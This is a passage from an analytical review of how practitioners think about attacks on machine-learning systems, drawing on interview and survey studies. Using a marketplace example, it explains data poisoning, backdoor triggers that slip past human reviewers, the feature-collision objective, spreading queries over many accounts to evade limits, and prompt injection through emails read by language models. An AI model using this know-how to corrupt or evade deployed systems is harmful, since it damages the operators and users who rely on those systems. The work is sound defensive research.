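| The model is soon out of date | – | – | – | 3 |

Respondents' most common reason for judging an attack unlikely or already handled was that it didn't fit their use case (42 codes). The next was that outsiders couldn't reach their data or models (35 codes), followed by doubts about attackers (21 codes). The "use case" label is broad, though, and includes a respondent who thought extraction unlikely because using the model "requires domain knowledge" that outsiders lack. That is a doubt about the attacker's ability, and it isn't convincing, because the person most likely to copy a model is a competitor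 who knows the same domain.

### Who would bother?

P1, who worked in human resources, struggled to imagine "what an attacker might gain". P20, who worked in healthcare, wondered what anyone could achieve "by fooling our model". A survey respondent thought no one "would be sufficiently motivated" to poison the company's data.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) makes the general point that attackers go ahead with an attack only if the benefit exceeds the cost. An attacker who thinks this way needs s × g > c, where s is the chance of success, g the gain and c the cost.

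Someone who imagines a single fooled prediction will underestimate an attacker's motive, because the attacker can reuse a picture that works. Suppose the dealer at the photograph company needs an evening to look for a version of a knife picture that the classifier accepts. He values the evening at €100 and has a 20% chance of finding one. If he makes €15 on a knife and wants to sell only one, his expected gain is €3 and he won't bother. But if he reuses the picture to sell 60 knives, his expected gain is 0.2 × €900 = €180, and the evening is worth it.

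The same company gives attackers very little reason to try membership inference, because hardly anyone would pay to learn whether a particular saucepan was once for sale. The insurer with the photograph of a watch is a rare exception. It is reasonable to ask who would bother with an attack, but the answer can differ for each attack on the same model.

P1's difficulty is surprising given P1's field. A survey respondent had seen job applicants spam a recruitment system because they wanted to be hired, which is an ordinary motive. P1 may still have been right about P1's own product if it didn't rank applicants.

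P20's doubt is also hard to judge without knowing who used the model. If a model only sets the order in which a doctor reads scans, and the doctor will read all of them, it's hard to see who would profit from a wrong output. But if an insurer pays a clinic according to what the model finds, the clinic profits from a serious finding, so the attacker would be a customer rather than an outsider.

Attackers also need less ability than the research papers suggest. P10 thought that criminals who exploited gaps in AI systems to commit fraud "probably don't know" what adversarial machine learning is, and P10 had seen no systematic, scientific approach to such crime. Mink and colleagues cite attackers who got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, to impersonate victims.

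### Somebody else's job

P1 called machine learning security a "concern of the other teams". P3, who worked at the same healthcare company as P18 and P20, thought the main vulnerability was that "the client would be compromised".

P3 may have been right about where an attack would start. If only one hospital can send data to a model, an attacker probably has to go through the hospital. But an attacker who took over the hospital's account could do whatever the hospital can, including sending altered inputs or a great many queries. The model would still be exposed to these attacks, even if the client's poor security let the attacker in.

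Mink and colleagues heard much more often in their interviews that security was someone else's job. An engineer who worked on logistics said that the security programmer should defend the model. A data scientist who valued real estate would have left a resulting bug to the web developers, and an analyst of government finances expected "the security guys or the IT guys" to look after the models. The researchers note that participants handed off the work whether or not the other person knew anything about machine learning. Only one of the 21 participants had a dedicated team for such attacks, and another said that there was "no person as such, responsible for the security".

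Passing responsibility to another team is sensible if that team knows it is now responsible. For example, the photograph company's web developers are better placed than its data scientist to cap queries. But a backdoor can look harmless to every team. When the dealer posts his pictures with yellow stars, the web developers see valid uploads, the security team sees no intrusion, the reviewers see a few blurry knives, and the data scientist sees an accuracy figure that hasn't changed.

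Some practitioners in the same study took on responsibility that nobody had given them. A software engineer who classified survey participants' profiles removed private information from the data, "not because anyone asked me to" but because it seemed right. This reduces what a leak could reveal, but the protection depends on one conscientious person staying in the job.

### Closed data and closed models

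Survey respondents most often dismissed both poisoning and evasion because they believed attackers lacked the necessary access. "No one can access the training samples", one wrote. Grosse and colleagues call this reason "data access control defense" in their short paper on the survey and "no data access" in the longer one. The first label suggests that a company has put up a barrier, and the second that its product never needed outside data. Respondents probably meant one or the other.

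*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* provides a rough check on such claims. It reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, about who could access their data and models. About 72% said that third parties couldn't access their training data, and only 7% said it was public. So the respondents who dismissed poisoning in 2022 because outsiders couldn't access their training data were describing a common situation.

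However, outsiders can still supply the data in a dataset they can't access. Among those who kept their training data inaccessible, 47% took none of it from public sources. Adding up the reported groups, at least 42% took some, and 10% took more than three quarters of it. The photograph company would also answer "not accessible", although outsiders took every photograph in its collection.

Access control keeps intruders out of that collection, but people can still use the upload and report buttons, as the company intends. Kakkad and colleagues found similar trust in general protections. Two of their 12 participants felt that companies could avoid attacks through basic security hygiene, and another wanted to encrypt data to prevent tampering. Encryption would protect a photograph once the company had stored it, but the company would encrypt the pictures with stars along with the rest.

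One respondent had a much stronger case for dismissing poisoning. Their training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so an outsider had little chance of interfering. An insider could still tamper with the data, like the labellers who feared automation and sabotaged their work. A model from elsewhere could also come with a backdoor already in it. In the 2023 survey, 48% of the practitioners took a third party's model and trained it further on their own data.

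For evasion, access is more evenly split. In 2023, 48% of the practitioners said that third parties couldn't query their model, and 40% said they could. Based on the combined answers about inputs, outputs and the model itself, about 35% had models open to evasion by someone who couldn't see inside them. The figure was also about 35% for extraction, and 37% for membership inference. A quarter of the participants left at least one relevant question unanswered, so the true shares could be higher.

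A model that thousands of paying clients can query might also count as "closed", because the researchers counted clients as part of the company and asked about third parties separately. A dishonest client would need no further access to attack such a model.

The access argument can go wrong, as it did at the podcast company in the 2022 survey. A respondent there dismissed evasion because several distributors stored the audio, so an attacker would have to corrupt it at more than one of them. Storing several copies protects a recording against changes after publication, but it doesn't help if the podcast's creator altered the audio before sending it out.

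Three more codes for extraction covered the argument that the attack doesn't apply to how the company deploys its model. One respondent expected to put the model on customers' devices, where a potential attacker would know it anyway. This is correct, since an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct a model they already have. But it means the company has accepted the loss of its model, and having the model makes evasion easier for an attacker.

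### What reviewers catch

Five codes for why respondents dismissed poisoning referred to people checking the data. "The training data is curated by us", one respondent wrote. At the photograph company, human review works well against the rival marketplace that reports saucepans as banned goods, because a reviewer can recognize a saucepan and correct the label.

It works less well against the backdoor. Suppose the dealer gets 300 starred pictures of knives into the collection as "allowed", and the staff check a random 2% of all photographs before training. They have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰) of seeing at least one starred picture, and on average they see six. They will probably correct those six labels and leave the other 294, because each picture looks like an ordinary mistake. To stop the attack, somebody has to notice that the mistakes share a star and look for more, which reviewers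 have no reason to do if they only check whether each label is right.

In clean-label poisoning there isn't even a mistake to correct. Kakkad and colleagues describe one version, called feature collision, in which the attacker creates a training example that closely resembles a chosen target in the model's internal representation. The dealer could start with a photograph of a saucepan, b, and a photograph t of the knife he wants to sell. If φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the model represents a picture x, he looks for the x that minimises

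‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term brings the model's representation of the picture close to its representation of the knife, and the second keeps the picture looking like a saucepan to a person. The weight β sets the balance between the two. A reviewer correctly labels the picture "allowed". The next classifier may then learn that pictures with this kind of representation are allowed, and accept the knife.

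This attack is harder than posting pictures with stars. The dealer needs to know φ or have a model that represents pictures in much the same way, and training can change φ enough to make the attack fail. A small company could reasonably decide that its opponents won't make that effort, but that decision depends on the dealer's skill and patience, not on the reviewers.

### Retraining and limits on queries

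Retraining makes a copied model lose value. This reason accounted for three of the codes for dismissing extraction, and one respondent said the company continuously updated its model, so "previous models don't have much value". Retraining may be enough protection for a model that predicts this week's demand for concert tickets. A copied classifier of banned goods loses value more slowly, because the appearance of items such as knives changes little over a few months. A rival can also make a new copy whenever the old one becomes too inaccurate.

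Retraining can also stop an altered picture from fooling a classifier, but it lets poisoned data affect the classifier. The dealer's stars would have no effect if the company never retrained its classifier. If his attack has already succeeded, retraining on the same collection will teach the new classifier the same association.

Research supports query limits better than most of the other protections. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* compares how many queries companies allow with how many published attacks use. Of 11 papers on evasion without knowledge of the model's internals, only two used fewer than 100 queries, and eight needed between 100 and 1,000. Of 40 papers on extraction, five used fewer than 100. A practitioner who enforces a limit of fewer than 100 queries for every outsider, as about 15% reported doing, has good reason to worry less about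 both attacks. About another 15% allowed unlimited queries.

The limit is hard to enforce on a person, who can open several accounts. If the photograph company allows 100 photographs per account per day, a competitor needs 1,000 days to send 100,000 photographs from one account, but only 20 days with 50 accounts. The dealer may need 1,000 queries to get his knife past the classifier, which would take ten days from a single account. He can upload his 300 starred pictures in three days.

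An attacker can also evade a model with almost no queries by using a different model to compute the altered picture, then trying it on the target. This can work because pictures that fool one model sometimes fool another. It often fails, but a limit on queries does not stop the attempts that succeed. In 7% of the cases in the 2023 survey, outsiders could submit inputs but not see any outputs, so this is the main option.

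### Protections that people had for other reasons

Some practitioners trusted protections that didn't fit the attack, and others had useful ones without knowing it. Bieringer and colleagues counted anything that makes an attack harder as a defence, even if it doesn't prevent the attack. Thirteen of the 15 participants (all 15 in the 2021 version) mentioned a conventional defence, such as encryption or passwords. In eight interviews, participants also mentioned a measure that hinders attacks on models, which they had often introduced to improve quality.

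P9, P15 and P18 had people check the system's work, but not to defend against attacks. P10 and P16 also used human checks and knew that these made attacks harder. Three participants used explainable models, whose decisions a person can trace to particular features of the input, but only one did so for protection. Four retrained their models, two of them partly to make attacks harder and the other two for other reasons.

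At the photograph company, an explanation tool could highlight the part of a picture that led to the decision "allowed". A reviewer might then notice that the classifier had based its decision on a yellow star in the corner and not on the knife. An engineer who installed the tool to find ordinary errors would get this benefit without extra work.

A company that doesn't know what a measure protects against may remove it without realising that it has lost that protection. Suppose the classifier becomes so accurate that reviewers rarely find a mistake. A manager who thinks of the reviewers as quality control will cut their number, and the error rate on ordinary photographs will hardly change. The dealer will then have a better chance of getting his pictures into the training data, but the manager won't be able to tell from the figures on the screen.

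P15, who worked in computational linguistics, had designed with attackers in mind. P15's company made little use of automatically generated text "because of potential adversarial behavior". Yet P15 called the machine learning pipeline the less critical security problem, since an attack would only make the system perform unexpectedly. If P15 was right about the consequences, low concern was reasonable there, but not at the marketplace, where an attack could lead to a knife going on sale.

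Nine participants believed they had protections that worked, but a measure against attacks on models came up in only eight interviews. So at least one of the nine was probably relying on conventional security alone. The researchers didn't test whether any of the protections worked, so we don't know how much of this confidence was justified.

### How many had met an attack

P9 wasn't concerned about unsafe uploads because the company had seen few of them. P9 did worry about the server's passwords, because anybody could "sniff it or something", but didn't mention having seen that happen. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since stories about stolen passwords are common enough that people can take the threat seriously without having experienced it.

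The survey supports the view that attacks on machine learning were rare in these practitioners' experience. When Grosse and colleagues asked whether respondents had met a circumvention of their AI systems, 24 people (17.3%) said yes, eight of them more than four times. Their descriptions fall into these groups:

| What respondents described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
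| Data breach | 6 |
| Other conventional attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

The five replies make up 3.6% of the sample. Excluding the two errors in autonomous vehicles, which may not have been deliberate, lowers the figure to 2%. Counting all nine unclear replies and all six data breaches as attacks on models would raise it to 14%. The true figure is presumably nearer the bottom of this range, but the answers don't allow a precise estimate.

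Respondents didn't expect this to change soon, which was reasonable given their own experience. About half rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it as high or very high.

The question seems to have missed some cases. The respondent who had watched users probe the company's spam and abuse filters mentioned this only when asked about membership inference, and the researchers didn't include it among the five. They also say the academics in the sample may have lowered the figure, because they had less opportunity to encounter an attack on a deployed product.

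Practitioners in some fields had seen far more attacks. P10 reported "plenty of cases" of intentional circumvention. A data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency told Mink and colleagues that adversarial machine learning concerned the team "because we see it all the time", and that to many engineers it "sounds like a boogeyman". Both worked in fields where someone had an ongoing reason to defeat the model. An average over all practitioners is a poor description of either of them, or of a forecaster of postal volumes, whom nobody has any reason to fool. The photograph company's situation is closer to P10's, because its classifier exists to stop people from doing something profitable.

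### Attacks that nobody was looking for

The absence of known attacks should reassure practitioners only if they would have noticed one. None of the 21 practitioners in the study by Mink and colleagues monitored their models for attacks, and several didn't monitor them at all. Only one had tested a model in advance for vulnerability to attacks. Some watched for ordinary problems. One engineer compared current data with data from a month earlier, and another practitioner investigated when a client reported errors.

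These habits would reveal some attacks. A flood of reports against saucepans would show up in a monthly comparison, and a buyer might complain about a knife. But a competitor who copies the classifier causes no errors, and neither does an insurer who asks about a watch. No client will complain about either, so a company can conclude almost nothing about extraction or membership inference from a lack of complaints.

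A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a share q of companies has suffered an attack, and a company that has suffered one notices it with probability d. If there are no false alarms, the share of victims among the companies that have noticed nothing is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q = 20% and d = 90%, the share is 2.4%, so a company that has seen nothing has little reason to worry. With d = 10%, the share is 18%, only slightly below the original 20%. These numbers are invented, but practitioners who don't monitor for attacks are surely closer to the second case for any attack that leaves the model's ordinary performance unchanged. Mink and colleagues make a similar point about public reports, which may understate the number of attacks because attacks are difficult to detect.

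Two later publications do little to show how common the attacks are. NIST's March 2025 taxonomy still documents only a few real cases of poisoning, the best known from 2016. In Kakkad and colleagues' 2026 survey, five of the 12 participants said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, a much higher share than the 17.3% who reported circumventions in 2022. But most of the 12 had worked in security, and the vulnerabilities may never have been exploited. The descriptions ranged from "indirect access to information of private nature" to embedded devices that someone could reverse-engineer. Only one clearly concerned evasion, in a defensive system whose feature extraction "could be evaded easily", and that participant didn't report that anybody had evaded it.

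## What shapes and changes practitioners' mental models

Most studies of why some practitioners know or worry more about attacks than others have looked at education, and their results seem to disagree. Bieringer and colleagues found no strong relation between participants' reported training and their understanding. In their 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that prior knowledge of machine learning security affected how concerned people were. Boenisch and colleagues found that awareness of attacks and defences was linked to years of experience but not to academic degrees.

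All three can be right, because understanding, concern and awareness are different outcomes. Suppose the engineer at the photograph company takes a course on membership inference. She now understands the attack and would say in a survey that she knows it, so her awareness has risen too. But she may worry less, having realised that a marketplace gives attackers little reason to try it. A colleague who has only read a headline about models leaking data may worry a lot despite understanding very little. Concern can also come first, since people who already worry about attacks have more reason to take a course on them.

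### Who had studied attacks

Fourteen of the 15 participants told Bieringer and colleagues about their training, which could be lectures, a seminar or private study. Twelve reported some training in machine learning, six in security and five in adversarial machine learning. This training seemed to matter little, and the paper gives two examples. P12 had completed lectures on adversarial machine learning but seemed to connect poisoning only with neural networks. P9 described model extraction correctly despite having no training in security or in attacks.

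Oddly, P12 reported having studied attacks but having no training in machine learning itself. P12 may have studied the attacks without studying the models first, or may have filled in the wrong line of the questionnaire. Of the other four who had studied attacks, P16 explained poisoning correctly, P14 and P19 described threats vaguely, and P6 worried about theft without saying how it would happen. Nobody knows what these four would have said without the training, so their mixed answers don't show that it was useless.

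Fourteen people are also too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the true correlation between training and understanding were 0.36, the value Boenisch and colleagues found for experience and awareness, a sample of 14 would give a statistically significant result only about a quarter of the time.

### The awareness score

Boenisch and colleagues calculated their awareness score from 13 items on a list of four attacks and 14 defences. Participants said whether each attack and defence on the list was unfamiliar, familiar, or already dealt with in practice. One factor explained 34% of the variation in answers to the whole list. All 13 items correlated with this factor at more than 0.45 and were consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha = 0.86).

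At least nine of the 13 must be defences, because the list had only four attacks. The score therefore measures which protections people know more than how they picture an attack. The original list also included ordinary measures such as access control.

Half of the participants scored below 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this relatively low, but the score can't show that, because it only compares participants with one another. The finding that 24% of participants had never heard of any of the four attacks is better evidence.

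The researchers then looked for factors that influenced the score. The p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no link between the factor and the score. The researchers corrected it for the number of tests.

| Possible influence | Result | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Years of working with machine learning | Correlation of 0.36 | 0.005 |
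| Developing models or tools, not only applying them | Developers scored higher | 0.018 |
| Size of the company | No significant difference | 0.109 |
| Working with personal data | No significant difference | 0.194 |
| How important participants considered security | Correlation of 0.07 | 0.62 |
| Level of academic degree | No significant difference | 0.827 |

Development work has a moderate effect. Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen developer would outscore a randomly chosen non-developer about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the role made no difference. Experience accounts for only about 13% (0.36²) of the variation in participants' ranks.

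Teaching people about attacks may still have an effect, despite the result for degrees. Almost all participants (96%) had at least a bachelor's degree, so the test mainly compared people with different university degrees, and a doctorate in physics, for example, may not cover poisoning. Only 25 of the 83 participants said they had learned about machine learning security at university, while 61 named practice and 56 private study.

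About 65% of participants rated securing their models as important or very important, but these ratings had a near-zero correlation with awareness of attacks and defences. This is the most direct evidence that practitioners' concern about security need not match their knowledge of it. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since the introduction said the survey was about security and privacy awareness.

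### Twelve people and six tests

Kakkad and colleagues claim a clearer effect of education. They report that work in security (p = 0.017), education in security (p = 0.035) and education in privacy (p = 0.001) were each associated with more concern about attacks on machine learning. They used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

They ran six such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008 (0.05/6). Only the p-value of 0.001 would fall below that, and it is a calculation error.

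The other values have a different problem, which the answers on security education illustrate:

| | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but no interdependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education in security | 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| No education in security | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Fisher's test calculates how often a table at least this lopsided would arise if education were unrelated to the answers. There are C(12, 7) = 792 ways to choose which seven of the 12 answers came from people with a security education. Of these, C(4, 1) · C(7, 6) · C(1, 0) = 28 give exactly this table, and 28/792 is the reported 0.035. But a p-value must also include every other table that is at least as unlikely. There are three, which can arise in 21, 7 and 1 ways. The p-value is therefore 57/792, or about 0.07, which isn't significant even without a correction.

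Kakkad and colleagues made the same mistake in all six tests. Recalculating from their tables gives:

| Background | Value reported | Probability of exactly this table | Correct p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in security | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.80 |
| Work in machine learning | 0.101 | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Work in privacy | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.43 |
| Education in security | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Education in machine learning | 0.056 | 0.057 | 0.07 |
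| Education in privacy | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.73 |

None of the six tests is significant. An appendix includes a seventh, which checks whether working in security is related to the answer to a yes-or-no question. Its reported p-value is 0.007, but the correct value is about 0.21.

It is also unclear what some of the tests compare. According to the questionnaire, the first three backgrounds are work experience and the last three are education. But the table for education in machine learning shows four yes answers, while the paper's participant summary gives five. The table for education in privacy does show five, so the researchers may have swapped the two tables.

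The outcome measure is also unclear. The paper describes it as concern about attacks but refers to a question about whether machine learning is essential in today's computing. The answers in the tables belong to a third question, about how relevant security is to machine learning. Someone can consider security highly relevant to the field without worrying about attacks on their own model.

The answers also don't clearly point in the direction the paper claims. Only one of the seven people with a security education chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five without. The order reverses when the top two answers are combined, since all seven people with a security education chose one of them, compared with four of the five without. A sample of twelve is too small to settle the question and could easily miss a real effect of education.

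### Learning what the job requires

The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had learned mostly what their projects required. An engineer can work for years without a reason to find out whether a model can withstand poisoning if no client asks about it.

This seems to conflict with the link Boenisch and colleagues found between experience and awareness, but ordinary projects do teach some of what their questionnaire covered. Up to half of their participants had used measures such as access control, cleaning data or tracking where it came from. Most didn't know specialised privacy methods such as differential privacy, which adds noise so that results reveal little about any one person. An engineer who gains experience with the ordinary measures could therefore score higher without having thought about attacks on models.

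Working in security doesn't guarantee a good understanding of these attacks either. P10, who worked in cybersecurity, told Bieringer and colleagues that the company designed its system with the standard attacks in mind and relied on monitoring because no protection is perfect. P4 and P19 worked together at another cybersecurity company. P4 couldn't yet imagine evasion in real life, while P19 saw threats everywhere.

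At the healthcare company, by contrast, three colleagues had similar views. P18 and P20 described attacks as break-ins, and P3 expected the client's system to be the weak point. They may have picked up these views from one another or from the company's documents, but all three had also spent at most a year and a half in their profession, so the effect of the company can't be separated from that of inexperience. Bieringer and colleagues suggest studying how mental models spread within teams. They cite earlier research in which people first orient themselves, then work out how their views differ, and finally combine them.

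A technique's name may also affect how much it concerns practitioners. Kakkad and colleagues asked eight people with experience of neural networks which types of network might have security problems. Four named generative adversarial networks, though only one of the eight had worked with them. The researchers suggest that even limited experience can raise concern, but at least three of those four had no experience with these networks. The word "adversarial" may have been enough to concern them, since some practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues confused these networks with adversarial machine learning.

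### Data protection law

Several participants brought up the GDPR unprompted. One of them, P6, told Bieringer and colleagues that because of it "we cannot just ignore the security aspects of the process". The researchers conclude that legislation might raise awareness of attacks on machine learning. Of the 14 participants who answered a question about their company's AI checklist, thirteen said it included performance, seven said privacy, and six said security.

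The earlier survey by Boenisch and colleagues suggests that the GDPR directs attention mainly to stored data. They asked 64 participants who worked in the EU how much it had changed their work with machine learning, and most said not at all. People who handled personal data reported significantly more change than those who didn't. But the changes they described were mostly in general procedures, such as safer storage, anonymisation, collecting less data and writing more documentation, and one participant had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

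The right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to delete their data, troubled participants most often. One pointed out that the company has to keep a link between each person and their data to find it later, which seemed to conflict with the duty to store no more than necessary.

People can sometimes tell from a model's output that a photograph was in its training data, even after the photograph has been deleted. If the seller of the watch asks the marketplace to delete the photograph, the company can remove it from the collection. But this month's classifier was already trained on it, so the insurer could still submit a copy and get a suspiciously high confidence score. An engineer who thinks of the GDPR as a law about databases would consider the request complete once the photograph was removed from the collection.

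The interviews and the survey are both too old to show whether later rules written specifically for AI have had a different effect.

### What an hour can change

Kakkad and colleagues tried to teach poisoning through two capture-the-flag exercises, in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal hidden text called the flag. They recruited 15 students who considered themselves security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, paid them $50 each and gave them 15 minutes per exercise.

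In the first exercise, a program started with no data and retrained itself after every sentence a student typed. The student had to raise the program's confidence above 80% on six test sentences, and 12 of the 15 students managed this. The second exercise used a bakery's chatbot that learned from customers' messages. Students had to send it misleading messages until it mistook the best-selling cookie for another product. None succeeded, although 53% thought they had enough time.

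The first exercise could still have been useful, because its players saw directly that a user's input changes the model's later behavior, which a customer would rely on to poison it. But these players were improving the model, as an honest user would, and only the second exercise required an attack.

The researchers asked the students for their opinions before and after the game. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security were unrelated, and more considered such games a good way to learn about subjects like machine learning. Their interest in machine learning stayed the same, and they were slightly less convinced that the games were good for learning about security. The questions didn't test whether the students could now recognise poisoning in another system. The study had no comparison group, and some students may have guessed which answers the researchers hoped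 for.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that a student's field of study was associated with a preference for this way of learning (p = 0.006). This test has the same fault as the others, and the correct p-value is about 0.07.

The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues seem to have changed some participants' views without being designed to. After the interviewers raised the subject of attacks on machine learning, six of the 15 participants said they felt insecure about it. Three of the six hadn't mentioned it before, and two had given it low priority. After the recording, some said their awareness had increased, and many asked how to defend against particular attacks.

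Asking for a defence is a better sign of real concern than a polite remark at the end of a conversation. But a mental model is supposed to last, and the researchers didn't measure whether these participants thought differently a month later, so we can't tell whether their mental models changed or they only paid attention for an afternoon. A study could test this by having practitioners draw their pipelines and possible attacks before a course and again six months afterwards, and comparing them with colleagues who hadn't taken it.

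### Security staff and language models

The studies from 2020 to 2022 mostly concern models that classify or predict, so their findings may not hold for teams that work with generative models. The students' exercises provide little evidence about generative models. Kakkad and colleagues describe the exercises as using generative AI, but the chatbot relied on a support vector machine to sort messages into product categories.

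In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, which watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them, and all had used large language models. They were analysts, engineers, managers and "red teamers", who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

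The researchers showed participants five risks of language models, such as invented answers and leaked data. They left out prompt injection and data poisoning to focus on consequences rather than methods of attack. Participants kept raising both anyway. One analyst, A2, warned that prompt injection could let an attacker "completely take over" a model and that no reliable defence existed.

Few respondents to the 2022 survey named an attack on machine learning unprompted, but we can learn little about change over time by comparing them with Thurner and colleagues' participants, because Thurner and colleagues selected security specialists with experience of language models and spent part of each interview on risks. Their participants mostly used models that somebody else had trained. The results don't show that a data scientist building a product on such a model would also think of prompt injection.

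Some familiar habits of thought appear in these interviews. Almost all participants agreed that hosting a model on the organisation's own servers would easily deal with data leaks. One engineer, E8, considered the risk of attack high for publicly accessible models and lower for private applications. This is reasonable if the private model reads only what employees write. But A2's centre had used a language model to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filters. The sender of such an email supplies part of the model's input without needing an account, so even a private model can read an attacker's instructions.

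The researchers' own categories also blur the line between conventional security and attacks on models. Their "adversarial attacks" category includes the case of a red teamer who found that a badly configured AI assistant gave him access to every employee's salary. That is mainly a failure of access control, though the assistant may have made the data much easier to find.

Participants also tended to look for the causes of failure outside the model. About half blamed invented answers on missing information about the customer's systems, and most attributed over-reliance to human factors such as time pressure. M3, a manager, thought that a technical system "is not biased, unless it [bias] is implemented". But trained models can pick up a bias from their data without anyone intending it. Thurner and colleagues note that their participants were experts in security, not language models, and may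 have misjudged some of the causes.

E6, an engineer who used language models daily, admitted not fully understanding them. E6 worried that a model might favour common threats over rare ones, but said "it's really not up to us", because another company provided the model and its training data. Practitioners in the earlier studies had passed responsibility to another team in the same building. A team that builds on a supplier's model has a stronger reason to do so, because it usually can't inspect the training data. But the team does decide which emails, documents and customer messages the model reads, and attackers can use those for prompt injection.
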